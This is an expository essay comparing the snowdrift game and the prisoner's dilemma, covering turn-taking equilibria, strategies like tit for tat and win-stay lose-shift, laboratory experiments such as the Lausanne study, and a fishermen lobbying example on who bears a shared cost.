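Turn-taking in the snowdrift game needs no penalty for skipping a turn. After every storm, one driver digs and the other stays in the car, and each is making the best reply to the other. A driver who refuses to dig on their turn gets 0 instead of 100 that day and gains nothing later. Turn-taking is therefore an equilibrium for every value of δ, even if the drivers will almost certainly never meet again.

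In the prisoner's dilemma, the player whose turn it is to give loses by giving, so they need a reason to do it. If a refusal ends all cooperation, giving is worthwhile when a chance δ of receiving *b* next time is worth at least the *c* given up now, which means δ ≥ *c*/*b*. Sharing requires the same minimum δ and yields twice the payoff, so Rose and Bill have no reason to take turns.

Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, found the same division in a wider family of games. Turn-taking is an equilibrium at any level of patience if the one-sided outcomes are already equilibria of the single round, and otherwise only if the players are patient enough. Their theorems cover games in which a one-sided outcome gives the pair more than sharing does. The drivers' game falls just outside this family because both outcomes give the pair the same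 total, but the argument about best replies still applies.

The drivers still have to decide who digs first. The driver who idles first has the higher expected payoff, since the storms may stop before the turns even out. The expected difference is 200/(1 + δ), or about 105 when δ is 0.9, which is small compared with the 2,000 or so that each driver can expect in total.

If they cannot talk, they can arrive at turn-taking by trial and error. Lau and Mui's players choose at random until one happens to work while the other idles. From then on, each copies what the other did in the previous round, so they swap roles every time. According to Lau and Mui's equations, with δ at 0.9, each driver should dig with a probability of about 67 per cent until the roles differ. That takes a little over two storms on average, and each driver can expect 1,956 in total, compared with 2,000 if they had shared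 from the start.

Lau and Mui found that a wider gap between the good turn and the bad one lengthens the search in some games, because both players hold out for the good turn, but not always in chicken. If holding out together is very bad for both, the players start by holding out less than half the time, so they often both give way. A wider gap makes them hold out more often, which brings the probability closer to one half and makes their choices more likely to differ. A wider gap lengthens the search only when that probability passes one half.

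One driver could instead dig after every storm while the other never does. Like turn-taking, this pattern is an equilibrium for every δ and needs no threats. The drivers cannot tell from the payoffs alone which of the two patterns to follow.

### When the players know the last round

So far the players have never known which round would be their last. Suppose instead that Rose and Bill know they will meet exactly twelve times. In the twelfth round, neither can gain later by cooperating now, so both defect. Since they will defect in the twelfth round whatever happens in the eleventh, neither has a reason to cooperate in the eleventh. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the only equilibrium outcome is that they never cooperate.

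This argument works only if the last round has a single equilibrium. The drivers' game has several, and they can choose among them based on how each has behaved. Suppose they share the digging after each of the first ten storms, then each dig alone once. A driver who cheats during the first ten has to dig alone for the rest of the winter. Cheating after the tenth storm gains 100, but the cheat then earns 100 + 100 in the last two rounds instead of 300 + 100, a loss of 200. So neither driver cheats, and each earns 2,400 over the winter.

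The economists Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved a general version of this in 1985. As FAO explains, their theorem applies to games with several single-round equilibria, where each player's payoff differs from one equilibrium to another. Under fairly general conditions, if such a game lasts a long but known number of rounds, its players can earn almost any average payoff they could have earned by playing forever. A known end therefore matters much less in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one single-round equilibrium.

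FAO illustrates the theorem with the two fishermen from its second game of chicken. Each earns 4 if both send out one boat and −1 if both send out two; if only one sends two, he earns 6 and the other earns 1. Unlike the drivers, the fishermen do worse by taking turns, which earns each an average of 3.5, than by both sending out one boat every time.

In the mixed equilibrium, each player sends one boat half the time and has an expected payoff of 2.5. Under a plan that FAO takes from the game theorist Roger Myerson, each player sends one boat until the last two rounds, when both play the mixed equilibrium. If one player breaks the plan before then, he sends one boat for the rest of the game while the other sends two. He accepts this because sending a second boat would lower his payoff from 1 to −1.

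The temptation is greatest just before the final two rounds:

- Cheating raises the fisherman's payoff from 4 to 6, a gain of 2.
- In each final round he then gets 1 instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.5.
- One final round would cost him less than he gained, but two cost him 3.

Two final rounds are therefore enough to protect any number of earlier rounds. Over twelve rounds each fisherman earns 45 on average, compared with 48 if they could share every time and 42 if they took turns throughout. They could each earn 47 by ending with one turn each, as the drivers do, but they would need to agree on who goes first, which the mixed equilibrium doesn't require.

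### How repetition can prolong refusal

Repeated play can sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones. FAO notes that a player may refuse to contribute for many rounds to build a reputation for toughness, hoping the other will give in.

A driver who has trained the other to dig gets 300 a storm, compared with 100 for digging alone and 0 when nobody digs. With δ at 0.9, a driver who would otherwise dig alone forever, and who is sure that the other will eventually give in and keep digging, should be willing to wait through up to ten storms with the road blocked. If both drivers think this way, neither gets home for a long time. Rose and Bill cannot get into this contest, since neither would ever cooperate with a constant defector.

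Refusing to dig can even be part of an equilibrium that gives the pair a lower total per storm than any equilibrium of the single round. Suppose the drivers follow a three-storm cycle. After the first storm nobody digs, after the second the northbound driver digs, and after the third the southbound driver digs. Together they earn 800 per cycle, or about 267 per storm, compared with 300 if they choose at random and 400 if one driver always digs. Anyone who digs when nobody is supposed to must then dig alone forever. If δ is above about 0.71, neither driver gains by breaking the pattern.

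Two people are unlikely to settle on this plan. But a penalty can enforce a wasteful custom as well as a useful one, so an equilibrium of the repeated game isn't necessarily good for the players.

### Tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift

Tit for tat protects sharing in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game. Suppose that in the snowdrift game one driver follows tit for tat and the other alternates between idling and digging, starting with idling. The two then take turns digging, and the cheat earns 300, 100, 300 and so on instead of 200 every time. Because the storms might stop at any point, getting the 300 first makes this slightly better than sharing for every δ below 1. If Rose tried the same thing in the prisoner's dilemma, she would earn 400, −100, 400 and so on instead of 300 every time, which is worse whenever δ is above a quarter.

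For the same reason, accidents between two tit-for-tat players do less damage in the snowdrift game. If Bill forgets to hand over a cap, he and Rose start taking turns refusing, and their average payoff falls from 300 to 150 a round. The drivers also start alternating after a slip, but their average stays at 200. They lose only when a second slip leaves both refusing storm after storm. If slips are rare and play goes on long enough, either pair will spend about a quarter of the rounds both cooperating, half alternating and a quarter both refusing. The average is then 150 a round in both games, which is half of what Rose and Bill would get by always cooperating and three quarters of what the drivers would get.

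A different rule works better when players make mistakes. A player using *win-stay, lose-shift*, also known as Pavlov, repeats the last choice if it earned one of the two higher payoffs and switches if it earned one of the two lower ones. Suppose both drivers follow this rule and one idles by mistake. The shoveller gets 100 and switches to idling, while the idler gets 300 and keeps idling. After the next storm nobody digs, the road stays blocked, and both get 0. Both then switch to shovelling, so they share the work again after the following storm.

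That single blocked road also works as a credible penalty. A driver who spoils it by digging gets 100 at once, but the outcome is one-sided again, so the rule calls for another round of refusal before sharing can resume. With the drivers' payoffs, following the rule is an equilibrium if the continuation probability δ is at least 1/2, the lowest threshold any penalty can achieve. So a driver can credibly threaten to refuse once, though not forever. Here too, sharing is harder to sustain when the work is light. If clearing the drift costs only 30, δ must be at least about 0.95, because refusing once gives up nearly as much as a round of sharing would bring.

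Win-stay, lose-shift depends on what a player counts as winning. A driver who is satisfied with 100 will keep digging while the other keeps idling. Doebeli and Hauert's 2005 review describes work by Posch and colleagues on players with different aspiration levels, which found that the rule can establish cooperation in both games. The review also cites evidence that repeated play generally makes contestants less aggressive, but there were only a few studies of the repeated snowdrift game at the time.

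### Evolving populations

Ramazi and Cao modeled a large population whose members use one of four rules: always cooperate, never cooperate, tit for tat, and suspicious tit for tat, which starts by defecting. Each rule spreads when it earns more than the population average. They proved that the population always settles into a steady state and that adding the two conditional rules raises the share of cooperators.

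They were surprised to find that unconditional cooperators were the most persistent. Whatever the snowdrift payoffs, these cooperators survive from some starting mixtures, which is not true of any of the other three rules. This may be because they do well among drivers who never dig. Over twelve storms, a newcomer who always digs earns 1,200 in such a group, while a tit-for-tat newcomer earns 100 and the idlers earn nothing from each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional cooperator in the same position would lose 1,200.

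In *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023) studied rules that respond only to the opponent's last choice and asked which score best against opponents chosen at random. In the repeated snowdrift game, the highest scorers are nearly the opposite of tit for tat, since they always defect after the opponent cooperates and sometimes cooperate after the opponent defects.

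Such a rule does well against random opponents and badly against itself. The extreme version, which Molnar and colleagues call the Bully, defects first, then defects if the opponent has just cooperated and cooperates if the opponent has just defected. Two drivers who both follow it stay in their cars after the first storm, dig after the second, and keep alternating. Each averages 100, less than if they both decided by tossing a coin. Success against random opponents is therefore weak evidence that a rule would last in a population where successful rules become common.

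In Nowak's simulations, players using these rules do meet each other as the rules spread. Players remember one or two previous rounds, occasionally try new rules, and tend to copy others who earn more. In populations of 1,000 where players often tried new rules, those who remembered two rounds reached the highest possible average payoff in nearly every game. They shared or took turns, whichever gave the higher total payoff. For the two drivers, sharing and taking turns give exactly the same total.

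In snowdrift games, players who remembered only one round often failed because of what Nowak calls the *Hold-trap*. After a round in which only one player cooperates, the two can either swap roles or keep them. Random starting populations tended towards keeping them, and selection then favoured versions of that habit that wasted some of the possible payoff. Players who swapped roles would have done better as a group, but they could not spread among players who kept theirs.

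However, Nowak's definition of the snowdrift game is broader than the one used for the drivers. It includes games in which S is higher than R, so a player would rather work alone than with a partner, and in his simulations the trap seems to occur only in those games. For the drivers, S would be higher than R only if two people shovelling got in each other's way so badly that together they had to do more than twice the work of one person shovelling alone. With the drivers' order, T > R > S > P, a one-round memory was enough to avoid the trap.

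### Turn-taking in the laboratory

People do learn to take turns, though often slowly. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had 24 pairs choose between a freeway and a side road 300 times. If both took the freeway, each got 0, and if both took the side road, each lost 200. If they split up, the one on the freeway got 300 and the other lost 100. The freeway is the dominant choice, but a pair that alternates averages 100 each per round. Many pairs began by crowding onto the freeway and later learned to alternate. One pair, which the researchers present as representative, began alternating steadily only after about 220 rounds.

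They reproduced the main findings with a win-stay, lose-shift learning model in which players also experiment occasionally. They also proposed that people will come to alternate when T + S is greater than 2R and will share otherwise. For the drivers, T + S equals 2R. Taken literally, the proposal implies that they will share, but both patterns give the same total payoff, so total payoff gives them no reason to prefer either.

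*The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Kloosterman and Mago, 2023) studied pairs who had more reason to avoid doing the same thing. One volunteer is enough, and in the usual form of this game volunteers do not split the cost, so a second volunteer's effort is wasted. Turn-taking was the most common pattern when both players had the same cost. When one player always had a higher cost, behaviour varied widely between pairs. The player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer, which is efficient but leaves that player with more of the work.

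Kloosterman and Mago also tried assigning the higher cost at random in each round. In theory, this settles whose turn it is, because the player with the lower cost in that round should volunteer, but the players still did not coordinate perfectly.

Not every pair that coordinates does so fairly. In *Learning to alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard discuss experiments on the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing it. Pairs often either learned to alternate or quickly settled on one player's favourite outcome and stayed there, which corresponds to one driver digging after every storm.

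*The Courtesy Game* (Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues, 2025) tested a dilemma in which the players are in unequal positions and the efficient solution is to alternate. Players took turns only when they kept the same partner, and then only in a few groups where certain players took the lead.

A driver who wants to start taking turns has to lead in a similar way, by digging first and then staying in the car after the next storm. The first step carries little risk, since digging alone yields 100 when the other driver won't help. The second is riskier because the other driver may have concluded from the first storm that someone else will always dig. If so, the road stays blocked until one of them digs.

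## Students in Lausanne playing both games for twelve rounds

Most experiments on turn-taking use a single game, so they don't show how people respond to the difference between the two games. In 2006 Kümmerli and colleagues had 96 students at the University of Lausanne play under the same conditions, half with Rose and Bill's payoffs and half with the drivers'.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers paired the students at random within groups of six. Players could see the instructors but not each other, and they did not know who their partner was. The games alternated from one group to the next, so 24 pairs played each one. In every round, each player held up a card marked C or D. An instructor then put the highest possible payoff in Monopoly money in front of each player and took back whatever that player had not earned.

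Every pair played twelve rounds, but the instructors had told them that the game could end at random after any round, so the students could not reason backwards from a known last round. The Monopoly money was worth nothing outside the room. In each game, only the four highest scorers out of 48 won prizes, of 40, 30, 20 and 10 Swiss francs.

The researchers used different values of *b* and *c* in the two games so that the four payoffs would average 150 in both. With these values, a player whose partner cooperates also gains 100 by defecting in either game. In a single round, the best reply therefore differs between the games only when the partner defects.

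### More cooperation in the snowdrift game

The students cooperated in 48 per cent of their choices in the snowdrift game and 29 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The standard errors were two and three percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In both games, cooperation was highest in the first round and then fairly steady. Students who had heard of game theory, a little under a third of the total, cooperated about as much as the others.

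For a single round, the predicted rate of cooperation is 50 per cent in the snowdrift game and zero in the prisoner's dilemma. The students cooperated more than predicted only in the prisoner's dilemma, and Kümmerli and colleagues concluded that repetition maintains cooperation in the snowdrift game without increasing it.

That conclusion requires a comparison with students who played just one round, and the experiment had none. People often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even with a partner they will not meet again. In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016), 541 people at a fair in Barcelona played several rounds with random partners and randomly chosen payoffs. Their rate of cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas was also 29 per cent. The exact match is partly luck, since the payoffs differed,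 but the result makes zero a poor estimate of how often the Lausanne students would have cooperated without repetition.

The snowdrift result is weak for a different reason, because the drivers' payoffs put the mixed equilibrium at one half, the same rate expected from students who ignored the table and held up cards at random. A cost that put the equilibrium at 20 or 80 per cent would have been a harder test. In Barcelona, where the payoffs varied, people cooperated in 40 per cent of their snowdrift choices, while the equilibrium averaged 50 per cent.

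### Did the students take turns?

Perfect turn-taking would also produce 50 per cent cooperation. The earnings help distinguish turn-taking from random play, because a pair in the snowdrift game loses money only when both players refuse to dig.

Kümmerli and colleagues report snowdrift earnings separately for women and men, and the two averages combine to about 1,740 per player. A pair that took turns for all twelve rounds would have earned 2,400 each. The students therefore earned about 73 per cent of what was available, so both players refused in about 27 per cent of rounds. If each player had cooperated independently 48 per cent of the time, both would also have refused in 27 per cent of rounds (0.52²).

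The other outcomes follow from the same two averages:

| Outcome of a snowdrift round | Implied by the Lausanne averages | Independent choice at 48% | Perfect turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dig | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| One digs | 49% | 50% | 100% |
| Neither digs | 27% | 27% | 0% |

As a group, the students coordinated no better than if each had chosen by tossing a slightly biased coin. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, a continuous-time laboratory experiment, players also came close to the mixed equilibrium when they had no separate roles.

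This is an inference from averages, which could hide some well-coordinated pairs if others did worse than chance. Lee, Kim and Cho (2015), in *Self-concept in fairness and rule establishment during a competitive game*, found such a mixture among 36 pairs of Korean students who played chicken 100 times. Twelve pairs mainly alternated, nine kept crashing, two kept avoiding each other, and in one pair the same player nearly always gave way. The other twelve had no clear pattern.

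At most six of the 24 snowdrift pairs in Lausanne can have taken turns throughout. A player who takes turns cooperates after a round in which they defected and their partner cooperated. The researchers labelled players who usually did this "tit-for-tat-like", and only 12 of the 48 snowdrift players got that label.

If six pairs had alternated perfectly, both players in the remaining eighteen pairs must have refused in about 37 per cent of rounds, compared with the 28 per cent expected by chance at their rate of cooperation. The spread of earnings makes six such pairs somewhat unlikely, though a few coordinated pairs remain possible. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 420 per player. Independent random choice would give about 390, and six perfectly alternating pairs among otherwise random players would give about 500.

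Twelve rounds may be too few for alternation to emerge, given that the representative pair in Helbing and colleagues' route-choice experiment needed about 220. Lee and colleagues gave their pairs 100 rounds of a game in which, as in the snowdrift game, avoiding together and alternating pay the same on average. Six times as many pairs alternated as kept avoiding together. The researchers suggest that alternation is more stable because a player who skips a turn loses money too, as in the snowdrift game.

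Earnings in the prisoner's dilemma cannot show whether a pair coordinated, because the pair's total depends only on the number of gifts. Pairs earned about 1,040 on average, or 29 per cent of the 3,600 available, which was also the rate of cooperation.

### Strategies and sex differences

Kümmerli and colleagues used the same test to classify players in both games. If a player usually defected again after exploiting a cooperator, the researchers classified that player as using win-stay, lose-shift, which they call Pavlovian.

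| Label | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat-like | 7 | 12 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 15 | 17 |
| Undefined | 26 | 19 |

Players with either of the first two labels earned more than the undefined players in both games, and the researchers concluded that both strategies succeed in the snowdrift game as well as the prisoner's dilemma. The labels are too loose to support much of this conclusion, because a player who always defects also defects after exploiting a cooperator, and so can count as a win-stay, lose-shift player.

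The labelling also biases the comparison of earnings. A player could be labelled only if they had defected against a cooperator in at least two rounds, which are the rounds with the highest payoff. Players whose partners hardly ever cooperated went into the undefined group, and their low earnings may have reflected their partners' choices more than their own strategy.

Women and men behaved alike in the snowdrift game, but in the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men. Women also earned more in that game, averaging 1,441 compared with 783 for men. The samples were small, with only five all-female pairs, nine mixed pairs and ten all-male pairs in the prisoner's dilemma. Part of the difference in earnings may come from the pairing, since ten of the 19 women had a female partner, compared with nine of the 29 men. *Sex differences in cooperativeness*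 reports an experiment with 97 men and 97 women in southern Siberia in which men cooperated slightly more often, in 45.9 per cent of their prisoner's dilemma choices compared with 43.3 per cent for women.

### How the prizes and payoffs may have mattered

Only the top scorers won cash, so the students were in a tournament. Kümmerli and colleagues acknowledge that paying everyone according to their earnings might have changed cooperation rates, but expect any change to be similar in both games.

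One reason to doubt this is that prizes for a few top scorers encourage gambling, since neither a low score nor an average one wins a prize. Suppose a driver expects the other to dig half the time. Digging scores 200 or 100, and staying in the car scores 300 or 0. Both average 150, but staying is the bigger gamble. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating scores 300 or −100 and defecting scores 400 or 0, so the two choices are equally risky. The prizes may therefore have discouraged cooperation only in the snowdrift game, in which case ordinary payment would widen the gap between the games.

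The values of *b* and *c* matter more. Changing them leaves the predicted rate of cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma at zero, but can move the prediction for the snowdrift game almost anywhere between zero and 100 per cent. Rose and Bill's values would have raised the snowdrift prediction to 86 per cent, while a cost close to the benefit would have put it far below the students' actual rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

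In *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) had undergraduates play a snowdrift game in groups of five at six cost-to-benefit ratios. Without punishment, both cooperation and average earnings fell as the ratio rose. At a ratio of 0.2, the most common group had three cooperators. At 0.8 it had one, and in about a fifth of groups nobody cooperated. People therefore respond to the cost of the work, which the Lausanne experiment could not show because it used only one snowdrift payoff table. The results also make it unlikely that every snowdrift game produces more cooperation than every prisoner's dilemma.

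Payoffs affect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma too, even though defection is always dominant. Shields (2022) cites earlier evidence that cooperation in single-round prisoner's dilemmas rises with the total gain from cooperation. In Lausanne, mutual cooperation was worth 600 to a pair in the prisoner's dilemma and 400 in the snowdrift game. The students still cooperated more in the snowdrift game, which suggests that a lone cooperator's payoff mattered more than the total gain.

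### Later comparisons

Other researchers have also found more cooperation in the snowdrift game, but the size of the gap varies. In *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) recruited 286 people online, mostly in groups of four, to play six rounds of one game. In each round, players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a pot, which the program doubled and split equally. In the snowdrift version, everyone lost all their points for the round if the pot received fewer than 10. Some groups could see what the other members had given and earned, and others could not.

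| Experiment | Partners | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kümmerli and colleagues | Same partner, 12 rounds | 29% of choices | 48% of choices |
| Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues | Random partners and payoffs | 29% of choices | 40% of choices |
| Watson and colleagues, others' choices hidden | Same group, 6 rounds | 6.1 of 10 points | 6.4 of 10 points |
| Watson and colleagues, others' choices visible | Same group, 6 rounds | 4.9 of 10 points | 5.8 of 10 points |

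The online difference could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the effect of the snowdrift rule included zero. The online result is weak evidence against the Lausanne result, because the rule can rarely have affected anyone's best choice. Four players giving about 6 points each put 24 into the pot, well above the minimum. At that level, each extra point in either version returns half a point to the player who gives it, so the players in effect faced a prisoner's dilemma.

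The Barcelona experiment may help explain why the games differ. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had a computer sort people by how often they cooperated in four types of game, including these two. About 30 per cent of people defected in both and 17 per cent cooperated in both. Another 20 per cent, whom the researchers call optimists, aimed for the highest possible payoff and so also defected in both. The last clear group, the 21 per cent called pessimists, chose the action with the less bad worst outcome. They therefore cooperated in the snowdrift game and defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

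Most of the gap in cooperation between the games could therefore come from about a fifth of the players. If everyone had followed their group's rule exactly, and the 12 per cent with no clear rule had chosen at random, cooperation would have been 44 per cent in the snowdrift game and 23 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The actual rates were 40 and 29 per cent. The pessimists' reasoning is simpler than the equilibrium argument because they don't have to guess how often the other player will dig.

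Engle-Warnick (2007), in *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared the games using real money. In both games, each player earned 90 Canadian cents a round for mutual cooperation, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 180. In his prisoner's dilemma, which he labels hawk-dove, mutual defection paid 60 and cooperating alone paid nothing. In his game of chicken, mutual defection paid 30 and cooperating alone paid 60. Each game had 44 players, who met a new partner in each of 20 matches, and each match had a 0.8 chance of continuing after every round.

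Defection became more common over the session in both games. In chicken, this did not necessarily hurt the players, because two who always cooperated earned 90 each per round, while two who took turns defecting earned 120 each on average. Players in both games were also more likely to defect after their partner had just defected. In the prisoner's dilemma this looks like retaliation, but in chicken it could equally be turn-taking.

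Even in the drivers' game, where sharing and turn-taking pay the same, the rate of cooperation is a poor measure of success. If two drivers each dig 70 per cent of the time, independently, the road stays blocked after 9 per cent of storms and each driver earns about 2,180 over twelve storms. Two drivers who alternate each dig only 50 per cent of the time but earn 2,400. Compared with the single-round equilibrium, the Lausanne students did better in the prisoner's dilemma, where they earned about 1,040 and the equilibrium payoff is zero. The snowdrift players earned slightly less than the 1,800 expected at their mixed equilibrium.

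### Which game is the better model of human cooperation?

Kümmerli and colleagues argue that the snowdrift game may be the more realistic model because people who cooperate often benefit directly from their own work and share the effort. They add that it could explain high cooperation among unrelated people. In *'Snowdrift' game tops 'Prisoner's Dilemma' in explaining cooperation*, a 2007 news article, Kümmerli went further, saying that many natural situations are much more like the snowdrift game. He still found the prisoner's dilemma useful for mathematical models and for revealing differences between groups of people, such as the sex difference in his own study.

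The experiment is good evidence that people cooperate more when a lone cooperator still gains. It cannot establish how often people are in that position outside the laboratory, because the researchers set the students' payoffs. The case that the snowdrift game is realistic rests on examples such as the two scientists writing a paper, and one could list examples of the prisoner's dilemma too.

Measuring payoffs in real situations would help, but is hard. EvoLudo notes that field researchers often struggle even to rank the four payoffs, and gives this as a reason not to rely on the prisoner's dilemma alone. The same difficulty makes it risky to assume that a situation is a snowdrift game. Someone who sees two neighbours clearing a shared road can't tell whether either would have thought it worth clearing alone, and so can't tell which game they are in.

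Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, consider it unclear which kind of game did more to shape human social behaviour. In the usual laboratory prisoner's dilemma for groups, every contribution adds the same amount to the common benefit, which they suspect is rare outside the laboratory. When a group defends itself in a war, for example, a few more defenders may decide whether it survives, or may make no difference. Games in which the value of a contribution varies like this can have equilibria where some people contribute and others don't, as in the snowdrift game.

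If people acquired their habits in such games, they might bring those habits to the laboratory and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though defecting would earn them more. The snowdrift game would then help explain the 29 per cent in Lausanne as well as the 48 per cent. Raihani and Bshary also discuss other explanations, including habits formed in repeated dealings with acquaintances and the chance to find good partners by helping first. They expect people with snowdrift habits to cooperate some of the time or to contribute middling amounts. The online players who gave about 6 points out of 10 fit that description, but so would people trying to be fair without giving everything away.

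## Fishermen who need a lobbyist: deciding who bears the cost

The students in Lausanne could not talk to each other, and in the snowdrift game they did about as well as if they had chosen at random. Neighbours who need a job done can talk, draw lots, make threats or leave town, and each of these can change who bears the cost.

FAO's lobbying game is a good case for comparing these methods. Two small-scale fishermen, here called Ivar and Nils, each earn 10 from inshore waters that a fleet of foreign trawlers is about to enter. If the trawlers come, each man's income falls to 2. The government will keep the trawlers out if at least one of the men lobbies for it. Lobbying takes effort worth 4 in total, which the men split if both do it.

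| | The other lobbies | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Lobby** | R = 8 | S = 6 |
| **Do not lobby** | T = 10 | P = 2 |

If Nils does nothing, Ivar gets 6 by lobbying and 2 by also doing nothing, so he lobbies. If Nils lobbies, Ivar gets 8 by helping and 10 by going fishing, so he goes fishing. Nils reasons in the same way. This is the drivers' game with *b* at 8, *c* at 4 and an extra 2 in every cell. If both men choose at random, each lobbies two thirds of the time, by the drivers' formula. Nobody lobbies one time in nine, and each man gets 7.33 on average.

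### What a contract can settle

If lobbying cost 10 instead of 4, the fishermen would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing the cost would leave them with 5 each. A fisherman who lobbied alone would end up with 0 while his neighbour kept 10, and if neither lobbied, each would still have 2. By Sugden's argument, their only problem would be enforcing an agreement to share the cost, which a court could do.

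At a cost of 4, a court is much less help because, like the drivers, each man would rather leave the work to the other. How hard each can bargain depends on what will happen if the talks fail. If both would choose at random, each can expect 7.33, so neither will agree to pay more than 2.67 of the 4. Any split in which each man pays between 1.33 and 2.67 leaves both better off than no contract, so they can bargain within that range. But if Ivar persuades Nils that he will never lobby, Nils's alternative to signing is to lobby alone, so he will pay the full 4 with or without a contract.

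Sugden's claim is a little too strong if the shares can vary. When lobbying costs 10, a man who pays 7 of it still ends up with 3, which is better than 2, so the two could haggle in that case as well, though neither could hope to pay nothing.

The same neighbours can face both kinds of problem. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political scientist Michael Taylor describes two farmers whose crops depend on the same dykes and ditches. Either could do all the maintenance, and would if the other refused, so they are in the same position as the fishermen. Helping each other with the harvest is a prisoner's dilemma, because each farmer's help benefits only his neighbour.

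### Tossing a coin

Ivar and Nils could agree to toss a coin, with Ivar lobbying if it lands heads and Nils if it lands tails. Suppose it lands heads. If Ivar breaks the agreement, nobody lobbies and he gets 2 instead of 6. If Nils decides to help anyway, he gets 8 instead of 10. Neither gains by departing from the agreement, so they don't need a court to enforce it.

Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, an arrangement in which the players act on a signal from outside the game and none gains by ignoring it. Each man can expect 8, the average of 6 and 10, compared with 7.33 if they choose independently. The gain comes entirely from removing the one-in-nine chance that nobody lobbies. No scheme could give them a higher average, because their combined payoff is never more than 16.

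If lobbying cost 10, the coin toss would be useless. The loser would refuse to lobby, because he would get 2 by refusing and 0 by lobbying. At a cost of 4, the toss works without enforcement, as turn-taking does for the drivers.

Some fishing communities settle a similar problem by lottery. Lobster fishermen may outnumber the spots worth fishing, and two who fish the same spot both lose money. The FAO reports that such lotteries are fairly common. In other places the first to arrive keeps the spot, a rule much like the ownership conventions that can settle contests between animals.

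A coin toss treats the players equally, so it has a drawback for any player who expects to do better than the other. For example, a player who thinks he can get 10 for certain has no reason to accept an even chance of 6.

### Getting in first

Ivar might get his 10 by making himself unable to lobby. Suppose he sails for a distant fishing ground and will not return until the government has decided. If Nils knows that Ivar has gone and that nobody can reach him, Nils will lobby, because he gets 6 if he does and 2 if he doesn't.

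In the car version of chicken, a driver can do the same by disabling the steering wheel, leaving the other driver to swerve or crash. This works only if the other driver sees it happen in time. A secret commitment puts no pressure on the other driver, and it leaves the first unable to swerve if the other doesn't.

In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell used the game of chicken to attack the nuclear policy of his day. He compared what the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles called "brinkmanship" to a sport of "youthful degenerates" who drive at each other along a white line. He complained that people thought the sport immoral but admired the statesmen on their own side for playing it with hundreds of millions of lives. The payoffs have the same order in both games. Each government would rather back down than fight a nuclear war, but would much rather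 the other backed down, so each can gain by appearing unable to back down.

Committing to defect gains a player nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because it works only against someone who would rather do the job alone than leave it undone. If lobbying cost 10, Ivar could sail away and Nils would still do nothing.

It also fails if both men try it. Suppose each decides whether to sail away without knowing the other's plans, and they toss a coin to decide who lobbies if both stay. If one leaves and the other stays, the one who leaves gets 10 and the other gets 6. If both leave, nobody lobbies and each gets 2. If both stay, each gets 8 on average. These are the same four payoffs they started with, so being able to commit only moves the dispute to an earlier stage.

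Commitment therefore favours a player who can act before the other, or whose opponent has no way of committing. FAO adds that the other player must see the move as an unmistakable sign of intent. Between equals, one player can answer a signal with a counter-signal, and it may never be clear who moved first. Taylor thinks players who see the danger may both hold back and cooperate, but he expects such cooperation to be fragile because each could still do better by defecting.

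Taylor also suggests whaling as a real example. He argues that it resembled chicken from about 1947, and that Japan and the Soviet Union later behaved as if they were trying to convince other countries that they would never stop. By 1968 they were the only two major whaling nations left. However, Taylor (1987) notes in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'* that whaling had also become less profitable as whales grew scarce. That could have driven the other countries out whether or not they believed any threats.

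### When one party has more to lose

So far the two fishermen have had equal amounts at stake. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a member with a large stake is especially likely to provide what the group needs. He called a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain even after paying the whole cost, and he presumed that a privileged group would get what it wanted.

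Suppose Ivar has a bigger boat and would earn 30 without the trawlers and 6 with them. Nils would still fall from 10 to 2, and lobbying still costs 4. Ivar now has three times as much to lose as Nils. But if Nils lobbies, Ivar gets 30 by doing nothing and 28 by helping, so Nils lobbying alone is still an equilibrium. Ivar lobbying alone is also an equilibrium.

Taylor calls a pair like this "doubly privileged" and rejects Olson's presumption for it, but accepts the presumption when only one of the two would act alone. If the trawlers would cost Nils only 3, for example, he would not pay 4 to keep them out, and Ivar would have to lobby.

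In the random equilibrium, each man's probability of lobbying must leave the other indifferent between lobbying and not lobbying, so it depends on the other's stake and not on his own. Nils has less to lose, yet he would have to lobby with a probability of 10/11, or 91 per cent, while Ivar would stay at two thirds.

People don't seem to behave this way. In *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, Healy and Pate (2018) gave group members different costs for doing a job that would benefit everyone. Those with higher costs volunteered less often, and behaviour came closest to the more intuitive equilibrium when everyone knew everyone's costs. Olson's prediction may therefore describe people better than the payoffs alone would justify. If both men can see who has more to lose, that difference may decide who bears the cost, as a coin toss would.

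A difference in wealth can also leave the lobbying to the poorer party, because the richer one is often better able to move first. If Ivar has savings and can leave for the season, while Nils has to stay, Nils will do the lobbying.

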